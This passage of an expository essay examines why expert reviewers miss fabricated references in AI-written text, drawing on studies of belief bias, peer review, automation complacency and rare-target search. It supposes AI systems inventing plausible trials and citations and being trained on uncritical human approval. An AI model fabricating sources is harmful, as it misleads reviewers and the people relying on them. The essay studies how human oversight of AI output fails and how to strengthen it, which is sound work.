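Xu's account of how expertise works also casts doubt on whether it protects reviewers who agree with the AI. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training. If the AI names a different disease, the mismatch gives them a reason to examine its explanation, but they have no such prompt when it names the same one.

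A cardiologist might read that a drug lowers the risk of stroke, with an invented trial cited as the source. She already knows that the drug works, so she can accept the sentence without looking up the trial. A medical student who has never heard of the drug may accept the sentence too, but if he wants to know whether it is true, he has to look for the trial. The cardiologist could therefore be less likely than the student to discover that the trial doesn't exist.

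Expertise should still help when the support itself clashes with something the expert knows. The cardiologist may notice that a reported effect is far larger than any she has seen, or, like Nguyen, that a few failed tests can't justify a sweeping conclusion. But she has no such clue when an invented trial has a plausible name and an ordinary result, and a language model that has learned what real trials look like can easily write one.

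## The view that agreement lowers scrutiny

According to the view that agreement lowers scrutiny, most people, including experts, look hard for faults in the support for a claim only when they doubt or dislike the claim. A cardiologist who accepts an invented trial because she knows the drug works would therefore be typical.

Psychologists often say that readers ask "Can I believe this?" of a conclusion they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they dislike. One good reason is enough for them in the first case, but in the second they keep looking until they find a flaw or run out of ideas.

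### What readers do with arguments they dislike

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this idea into a model of memory search. When a person reads an argument, related material automatically comes to mind, including her own beliefs. If the argument fits those beliefs, she judges its strength right away. If it doesn't, she first searches her memory for anything that might undermine it, and whatever she finds counts against the argument.

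If an AI text cites a trial as evidence that the cardiologist's drug *raises* the risk of stroke, she thinks of the trials she knows, wonders about the dose and the patients, and may well open the source to see what went wrong. If the text says the drug lowers the risk, she recalls the same trials as reasons to agree. She may also use them to fill gaps in the text without noticing, for example by supplying a comparison group it doesn't mention. Edwards and Smith did not test whether people fill gaps this way, and their model covers searches of memory, not decisions to open a source.

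They tested the model on University of Michigan students, who had stated their views on seven issues four to six weeks earlier. Each student read a one-line argument for and against each position, such as abolishing the death penalty. Students were told to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise and to ignore whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, they rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as the ones they agreed with, and took significantly longer to read them.

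In a second experiment, Brown University students all read the same argument against the death penalty and then listed their thoughts. Those who disagreed listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, including 4.02 refutations, while those who agreed listed 3.45, including 1.11 refutations. Edwards and Smith had picked students with similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty, so a difference in knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Students with strong feelings produced the most refutations of an argument they disliked, though they often repeated one point in different words.

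The Michigan students showed no significant effect on two issues, random alcohol checks on drivers and death sentences for murderers under 16. They had reported knowing less about these than about most of the other issues. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students had less motive to refute arguments on issues they didn't know well. If so, experts may be especially prone to the bias, since they know the questions in their field well and often care about them.

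Recent experiments have extended the finding to the kind of argument people meet on social media. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) measured participants' beliefs about eight claims and then had them rate arguments of varying quality. The ratings depended more on their prior beliefs than on how good the arguments were. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* records one successful replication, in which participants also rated appeals to authority below inconsistent arguments, and both below good ones, so they could evidently tell good support from bad to some extent. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same effect of belief among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

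### Believable conclusions that do not follow

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument sound because its conclusion is believable. In the standard demonstration, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), students read short passages that each contained two premises and judged whether a conclusion followed from them.

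One passage said that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. These premises don't establish the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although it is obviously true. The premises would also hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. They do establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted in each of three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 participants.

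| Experiment | Believable, follows | Believable, does not follow | Unbelievable, follows | Unbelievable, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| 3 | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. They were much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusion. The second experiment showed that this bias toward believable conclusions did not depend on the surrounding prose or on having to explain an answer. In the third, students still accepted two thirds of the believable conclusions that did not follow, even though the instructions stressed that they should say yes if and only if the conclusion followed.

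Evans and colleagues offered several explanations. One is that people accept believable conclusions without examining the logic and check only the unbelievable ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Another is that students did check the logic, but misunderstood what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cigarettes don't rule out the true conclusion, so a student might see that the two are consistent and then accept the conclusion because she believes it. The materials may also have been unbalanced. People who rated the conclusions separately found the believable ones very believable and the others only mildly unbelievable, so belief may have encouraged acceptance more than disbelief encouraged rejection.

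Evidence on how long people look at such problems also counts against the idea that they simply stop checking. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reports that people seem to become aware of a conflict between belief and logic and then need time to resolve it. Reviewers may therefore notice a bad argument for a conclusion they believe. But a syllogism contains everything needed to detect the conflict, while a reader who never opens a cited source lacks the information needed to detect one.

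### The same study with a welcome or unwelcome result

Experts judge studies more often than they judge syllogisms. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how belief affects such judgements. The participants were 48 Stanford students, half of them strongly in favor of the death penalty and half strongly against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which method went with which finding.

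The students rated how well each study was done, from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favored deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. The details of the studies seem to have made the disagreement worse. When opponents saw only the result in favor of deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty. After reading about the method, along with criticisms of it and replies to them, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points away from it.

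Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found similar gaps in the quality ratings. But they reject the original experiment's other well-known conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes opposing camps further apart. Lord and colleagues gave every student the same mixture and had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) also found that mixed evidence seldom makes people more extreme. So people can learn from evidence and still grade its quality by whether they like the result. The bias in quality ratings is the more serious problem for a reviewer, whose job is to grade the support.

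### Scientists who judged research in their own field

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran a similar test on experts. He invited 75 referees from a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology to review a short, fictitious paper. The paper was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, a question on which behaviorists were under attack. All the referees got the same introduction and methods. Some got results that supported the behaviorist position. Others got the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third group got no results, and the rest got ambiguous results with a discussion that leaned for or against the behaviorist position.

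The paper also contained an unintended error. The methods section said that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed twelve children. Mahoney counted how many of the 67 referees who replied pointed this out.

| What the referees read | Average rating of the methods (0 to 6) | Referees who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the behaviorist view | 4.2 | 25% |
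| Results against it | 2.4 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, favorable discussion | 2.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavorable discussion | 2.7 | 29% |

This is close to the situation of someone reviewing an AI text. The error was a plain defect in the support and had nothing to do with whether the conclusion was true, and most of the experts who presumably liked the conclusion missed it. But each group had only 12 to 14 referees, so the 25% is three people and the 71% is ten. Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them.

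A further difficulty for this view is that the referees who saw no results, and so had nothing to agree or disagree with, noticed the error about as rarely as those who got welcome results. The comparison is rough, because the referees without results never saw the table and so had one clue instead of two. Still, it suggests that agreement may not lower scrutiny much below its usual level and that disagreement raises it. Edwards and Smith's results would fit this account equally well, because their study compared readers who agreed only with readers who disagreed. If this account is right, a reviewer with no opinion on a claim would check its support little better than one who believes it, and making reviewers more neutral would achieve less than giving them a reason for doubt.

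*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes a 1993 paper in which Jonathan Koehler put a similar question to scientists on both sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception (ESP). Koehler mailed a hypothetical ESP experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, varying its result and the quality of its methods, such as whether the judges were blind. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics replied, and both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their views. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

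Most of the written comments were negative, and well-designed experiments did not get significantly fewer negative comments than poor ones. Ersby suggests that skeptics who had given a low score could not always justify it in detail. A scientist can thus mark down an unwelcome study without finding anything wrong with it, so biased ratings alone are weak evidence of biased scrutiny, and counts of detected errors are better evidence.

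### A fabricated trial in two versions

Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested how many errors working reviewers at two orthopedic journals would detect. They wrote a report of a randomized controlled trial that never took place, and made two versions with identical methods that differed only in the main finding. One version reported that the treatments had different effects, and the other reported that they did not. Both contained the same five *planted errors*, mistakes that researchers insert to measure whether reviewers catch them. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) says there were 210 reviewers. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports the average number of errors they found and the scores they gave the methods.

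| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers were also significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. They found twice as many errors when the trial showed no difference, but the absolute effect was small. Readers of the positive version missed 4.59 of the five errors on average, and readers of the other version missed 4.15. If the positive result had not affected scrutiny, reviewers would still have made about 90% of the misses in the positive version. Peer reviewers overlook most planted errors in other experiments too, so the direction of the result cannot be the main reason they miss them.

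A positive result is only a proxy for what a reviewer believes. Emerson and colleagues did not ask the reviewers which treatment they expected to do better, and some may have expected no difference. Reviewers may also prefer a positive trial because it seems more useful to surgeons or more likely to be cited. Science News' *Journal bias* presents the finding as a preference for novelty, which is nearly the opposite of agreement with what one already thinks. When a trial finds no difference, a reviewer may wonder whether it was too small to detect one, and may notice other faults while rechecking the methods. Reviewers who intend to recommend rejection may also list errors they would have let pass in a paper they liked.

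Some experiments avoid the problem with the proxy by measuring or creating beliefs directly. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before they read about it. Those whose prediction came true rated the methods more positively. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, researchers gave one group evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe its theory strongly, so the researchers could test how belief affects the evaluation of new data without relying on people's existing opinions. Neither experiment tested specialists looking for errors in their own field.

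The preference for positive results may also be weaker than Emerson's experiment suggests. Discover describes a later, preregistered psychology experiment that used dummy submissions, and notes that earlier studies of this kind generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), a range that includes both no preference and a substantial one. The study also measured publication rather than scrutiny, and an editor may publish the same papers even if reviewers examine them unevenly.

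### Criterion or sensitivity

When reviewers miss more errors in work they agree with, the cause may be lower sensitivity (*d'*), a higher criterion (*c*) or both. The table gives both measures, calculated from the acceptance rates that Evans and colleagues reported. Rejecting a bad argument counts as a hit, and rejecting a good one counts as a false alarm.

| Experiment | *d'*, believable | *d'*, unbelievable | *c*, believable | *c*, unbelievable |
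|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.41 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | 0.75 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 0.89 | −0.74 |

The students' criterion shifted a great deal with believability, so they rejected unbelievable conclusions much more readily than believable ones. Their sensitivity also appears to fall when they believe the conclusion, as selective scrutiny would predict.

That second result depends on the assumption, built into the formula for *d'*, that good and bad arguments vary equally in how convincing they seem. In 2010, the psychologists Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit tested this assumption using confidence ratings and found that it failed for syllogisms. Using a model that allowed for unequal variability, they concluded that belief changed the criterion but not sensitivity. If they are right, students examined believable arguments just as well as unbelievable ones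 but judged them more leniently.

Experiments with everyday arguments have had similar results, and one suggests that belief helps people judge arguments. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, had people judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. In their first experiment, beliefs did not predict how well people told sound arguments from unsound ones. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones the more strongly they believed the claims. But this effect appeared only when the researchers reduced the strength ratings to two categories and applied a signal detection model, and they warn that the choice of model may explain it.

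These analyses weaken the claim that agreement stops people from examining an argument. They apply less to references, because participants in all of these experiments had the whole argument in front of them, whereas a reviewer may not open a cited source. The analysis also cannot settle what happened in Emerson's experiment, because counts of the planted errors reviewers caught measure hits but not false alarms. Reviewers of the no-difference version might also have made more unfounded criticisms.

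### Whether skill at reasoning makes the bias worse

Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that trained reasoners are more prone to belief bias, not less, and called this motivated numeracy. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) defines it as the selective use of a high capacity for reasoning to protect the beliefs one values.

In their experiment, some American participants read a table of results from a skin cream trial. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did more harm than good, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of the others, but it looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Numerate people were better at interpreting the skin cream results. On gun control, they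 did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between political camps was wider among the numerate than among the rest.

On this explanation, a person who likes the answer that the largest number suggests has no reason to check it further. Someone who dislikes it has a reason to calculate the percentages, but only a numerate person is likely to succeed. Numerical skill therefore widens the gap because it makes extra scrutiny more likely to succeed without prompting people to scrutinize a welcome answer.

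Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. This evidence does not justify assuming that more capable reviewers are more biased. Numeracy also differs from expertise in a field. A statistician knows from experience that raw counts can mislead and may calculate percentages out of habit, whatever she hopes to find.

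### When it is reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence

The strongest defence of unequal scrutiny is that it can be rational. Evidence that contradicts well-established knowledge is more likely to be wrong, and a reviewer with limited time should look for faults where they are likely to be.

Suppose a cardiologist is 90% sure that a drug works. She thinks 80% of trials in her field are sound and give the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 20% are flawed and do no better than a coin toss. A sound trial will then favor the drug with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and a flawed trial with probability 0.5. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that a trial is flawed, given its result, is:

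if it favors the drug: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.86) = 0.13

if it does not: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.14) = 0.47

She should therefore be more than three times as suspicious of the trial that contradicts her, even before reading its methods. Edwards and Smith similarly argue that searching for a fallacy takes effort, so it is worthwhile only when a fallacy is reasonably likely, and an improbable conclusion is a sign of one. Schooler, Baumgart and Franklin (2018), in *Entertaining without endorsing*, likewise use Bayes's theorem to argue that scientists can reasonably differ about how likely ESP is. Koehler's skeptics may have been right to give a lower rating to an experiment that seemed to show it.

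Edwards and Smith acknowledge that this defence works only if the reader already had good grounds for her belief. They note that many people probably did not form their views on abortion or gay rights by carefully weighing evidence. An expert usually has better grounds, but the defence is weaker on questions where her field is divided.

She can also count her belief twice. Before the trial, her odds that the drug works are 9 to 1. If she allows for a 20% chance that any trial is flawed, a favorable result should raise them to about 55 to 1. If she assumes the trial is sound because she agrees with it, and then treats it as new evidence, her odds rise to 171 to 1. If the trial was fabricated, it provides no evidence about the drug, and her odds should still be 9 to 1.

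The defence also works less well for fabricated references than for flawed trials. A flawed trial often gives the wrong answer, which is why a surprising result is a warning sign. An invented trial cited for a true claim gives no such warning. Suppose a system invents 10% of the references it gives for true claims and 40% of those for false ones. If the cardiologist is 95% sure of one claim and 50% sure of another, the chances that their references are fabricated are:

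claim she is 95% sure of: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 11.5%

claim she is 50% sure of: 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 25%

It makes sense for her to check the doubtful claim first. But even if she were certain of the other claim, its reference would still have a 10% chance of being invented. That figure depends on the system that wrote the text, and she can't work it out from what she knows about cardiology.

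## The view that attention lapses when a system is usually right

A cardiologist who uses the same AI system for months can learn roughly how often it invents references by checking enough of them. If it rarely does, she has a reason to check fewer. Human-factors research on how people work with machines suggests that she will also get worse at noticing the invented references that remain, whether or not she believes the claims they are cited for.

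Three findings from this research are easy to confuse. People detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. They monitor a machine poorly when it works reliably and they have other tasks. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Hours on watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed faint echoes from submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test to find out why. In his experiment, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, one small step a second. Now and then it took a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each later half hour. This decline in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*.

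Mackworth's volunteers did all the detecting themselves, so trust in a machine played no part, and they had no opinion about the pointer to defend. But the finding applies only loosely to a reviewer. The pointer's double steps were gone in a moment, whereas experts who screen medical images can look at each one until they choose to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A reference list also stays on the page. A reviewer who checks 200 references in an afternoon will probably tire, but her misses should then cluster towards the end, and a colleague could catch many of them by checking the list in reverse.

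### Machines that seldom fail

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on complacency. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

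Volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so fatigue can't explain the difference. Accuracy alone can't explain it either, because the constant group included people whose system missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the system was.

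A reviewer of AI text is usually more like the busy volunteers. She has to judge the argument, the wording and the omissions, often to a deadline, which leaves less time and attention for checking sources. She also can't tell from the surface of the text when its reliability has changed.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. They also conclude that automation bias affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience partly protected the radiologists they tested.

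A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, if that task is demanding enough. The harder it is to verify a machine's output, the more likely people are to trust it too much. This matters for references, since a reviewer may need an hour to check whether a paper supports the claim. Romeo and Conti (2025) discuss that review in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, and they review 35 more recent studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations from the AI are often not enough to reduce the bias, and that getting users to put more effort into verification is more promising.

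### Targets that hardly ever appear

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that making targets rarer raises the share people miss. Participants searched cluttered displays, somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint, for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). This *low-prevalence effect* differs from complacency because no machine does part of the work, and from the vigilance decrement because the target stays in view while people search.

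In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a leading explanation with two thresholds: the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before she reports a target, and how long she will search before she gives up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and tend to stop sooner. A reviewer applies the criterion once she has a source open and must decide whether it supports the claim. She reaches the quitting threshold earlier, when she has opened a few sound sources and decides that the rest are probably fine.

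Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

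False alarms, unlike misses, were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the study session (27%), although that difference was not statistically significant. Together, the miss and false-alarm rates give a criterion (*c*) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session. Sensitivity (*d'*) also differed, at 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the session, whereas a shift in criterion alone would have left it unchanged. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so some of the extra misses in the clinic may have had another cause, such as the demands of ordinary clinical work.

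Fleck and Mitroff challenge the effect in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| Experiment | Missed when targets were common (50%) | Missed at 10% | Missed when targets were rare (1–2%) |
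|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | – | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff argue that people often saw the rare tool but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They doubt that rarity explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan instead of under three. The later mammography study weakens that argument. Their result is also less clear than the title implies, because ten people are too few to dismiss a rise from 4% to 10% as chance. Still, a reviewer can return to a reference she has passed, so the part of the effect caused by hasty key presses shouldn't apply to her.

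Some kinds of target are much rarer than targets overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game, which is described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A reviewer might likewise get used to looking for invented papers and overlook an invented quotation from a real paper, a kind of error she has perhaps met only once.

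### From one reference in ten to one in 300

Suppose an AI system improves from fabricating 1 reference in 10 to fabricating 1 in 300. A reviewer who picks references at random must then open an average of 300 sources to find a fabricated reference, up from 10. At five minutes a source, that takes 25 hours instead of 50 minutes.

The chance of meeting at least one fabrication in *n* sources is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

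If she opens 24 sources in each document, she has a 92% chance of encountering a fabrication in one of the old system's documents and an 8% chance in one of the new system's. After twelve of the new documents, there is still a 38% chance that she has encountered none. If so, she could reasonably start to think that the system doesn't invent references.

To isolate the effect of the criterion, suppose instead that she opens every source and judges whether it supports the claim. Rearranging the earlier formulas gives her hit rate and false-alarm rate:

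z(H) = *d'*/2 − *c*

z(F) = −*d'*/2 − *c*

Suppose her sensitivity is 3, which is very good. With a criterion of 0, she catches 93% of fabrications and wrongly flags 7% of sound references. The table shows the results for 300 references.

| System | Criterion | Fabrications present | Caught | Missed | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 18 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 20 |
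| New | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.9 |

With the old system, 28 of her 46 flags are right, but with the new one only about 1 in 22 is, and every wrong flag takes somebody time to check. Most people would become more reluctant to flag anything. If her criterion rises to 1, she avoids nine tenths of the false alarms, but her miss rate climbs from 7% to 31% even though she is as able to detect errors as before. The sensitivity and the size of the shift are assumptions, but the miss rates are close to those that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured for common and very rare targets.

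A more accurate system can therefore make each remaining fabrication harder to catch without making its text worse. In the example, 0.31 fabrications per 300 references get past the reviewer, compared with 2 before, and only one would get past her even if she caught none. But she now catches a smaller share of fabrications than her earlier record implies, which could matter a great deal if the system invents far more references on an unfamiliar subject.

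### What a reviewer learns from her own checks

The low-prevalence effect depends partly on how people find out that targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, though this effect was weaker among the professionals. Without that feedback, the effect was small or absent.

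In some tasks without feedback, people become less strict about what counts as a target when targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which participants judged whether dots were blue or whether research proposals were unethical. As clear cases became rarer, participants counted more of the ambiguous ones. A reviewer who rarely sees an invented source might similarly begin to object to sources that are merely weak, which would help if she opened them.

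Reviewers seldom get quick feedback on a source they didn't open. They may still know from a benchmark result or long use of the system that fabrications are rare, and Lyu and colleagues note that such knowledge can produce the effect without feedback. Radiologists, for example, know that most mammograms are normal. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other specialties became more willing. If expectations from experience explain the difference, experts could be more prone to this effect than newcomers.

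People can also keep a criterion they formed under earlier conditions. Some of the novices in the blood-cell experiment did the version with feedback first, which ended with a long run of mostly normal cells. In the next part, half the cells were abnormal again but the novices got no feedback, and their reluctance to call a cell abnormal did not ease over 120 images. A reviewer who formed her habits on an accurate system might be just as slow to adjust if its replacement were worse.

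The carry-over also works in the other direction. Madhavan and colleagues trained students to find weapons in X-ray images of luggage, then tested them with new weapons in a set of bags, only a fifth of which contained one. Students whose training bags had all contained a weapon wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 2% for those who had trained at the realistic rate. Practice on material full of fabrications could therefore make reviewers suspicious of sound references as well as fabricated ones.

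### When it makes sense to stop checking

Leaving a source unopened is sometimes a reasonable choice rather than a lapse of attention. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for the choice to ignore information that would take more effort to obtain than it is likely to be worth. Suppose that a source takes five minutes to check and a missed fabrication takes ten hours to put right. If the reviewer recognises every fabrication she opens, checking one reference saves 60 minutes on average with the old system and 2 minutes with the new one, so she should open every source with the old system and none with the new one. If a fabrication could take 100 hours to put right, say because it is in a court filing, checking a reference from the new system saves 20 minutes on average, and she should open every source again.

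In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related criticism of complacency research. A person who misses a failure may still have divided her attention as well as possible, so the miss alone doesn't show that she was complacent. To establish complacency, researchers have to show that she checked the system less often than the best strategy required. Some volunteers in the flight simulation may have sensibly prioritized steering.

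This defence of leaving sources closed has two limits. The reviewer spends the five minutes, but somebody else usually spends the ten hours, so a choice that suits her can be bad for her organisation. Her calculation also depends on the fabrication rate, which she can't track after she stops looking. Gaube and colleagues recommend having people monitor a system's outputs in aggregate, in addition to those who judge them one at a time. An organisation that pooled the checks of 50 reviewers would notice a rise in fabrications long before any one of them could, and it could plant errors to measure how many the reviewers miss. Gaube and colleagues warn that without suitable arrangements, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

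### Whether agreement should matter

If lapses of attention alone explain the misses, the share of fabrications a reviewer misses should depend on the system's track record, her workload and how long she has been reviewing. When the text comes from one system and she is equally busy throughout, she should miss the same share under claims she believes as under claims she doubts. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the reviewer who used her doubts to choose which sources to open missed 90% of the fabrications under claims she believed and 20% of those under claims she doubted. If she had opened the same number of sources without regard to her beliefs, she would have missed 76% in each group.

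Studies of peer review offer a rough test of this view, although they involve no machine. Emerson's reviewers missed most of the planted errors whichever result they read, as expected if they generally paid little attention to such details. But Mahoney's referees noticed the error far more often when the results were unwelcome, and inattention alone doesn't explain that gap. Inattention might explain why reviewers missed so many errors overall, and disagreement might make people look harder at particular claims.

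The attention view could still hold if experts missed fabricated support more often for claims they agree with than for claims they doubt, because a sentence that contradicts what a reviewer knows may startle her out of a lapse. Agreement could also matter even if they missed both equally often. An expert who can't easily verify a system's references may judge its reliability by how often its conclusions match her own. A system that usually agrees with her will then seem accurate, and she may stop checking anything it writes, including the claims she doubts. Romeo and Conti similarly note that people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about AI may rely too much on models that reinforce their views.

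An experiment could separate these influences by varying the system's track record independently of the reviewer's agreement, and by including claims she has no opinion about. Trials with physicians come closest to this.

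## The view that AI text is shaped to be accepted

The text itself may contribute to a reviewer missing fabricated support, along with her agreement and inattention. AI text usually reads smoothly and often restates things she has read many times. Developers may also have trained the model on the approval of people who didn't open the sources either. And if someone asked the model for a source to support a particular claim, the request fixed the conclusion before the model had any evidence for it.

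### Text that is easy to read

Psychologists call how easily a person takes in information *processing fluency*, and many think that people treat it as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often, though the difference was very small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

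The effect of reading ease on truth judgments may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two similar online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. The effect looked less robust when the researchers pooled their results with earlier ones.

*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied both how familiar a statement's content was and how strongly its print contrasted with the background. The study used paraphrases, so participants saw familiar ideas in new words. Familiar content had more influence on whether people thought a statement was true, while contrast had more influence on how attractive it looked. If the same holds for prose, an AI text should gain more credibility from restating what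 the field already says than from its neat layout.

### Repetition and what the reader knows

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimated difference in truth ratings between repeated and new statements was 0.37 standard deviations, though it varied widely between studies.

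Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. Participants read a set of statements, then judged the truth of those and some new ones. A knowledge test showed which of the facts each person knew. In modeling the results, the researchers assumed that people first go by how easy a statement feels to process and search their memory only when that feeling of ease is absent.

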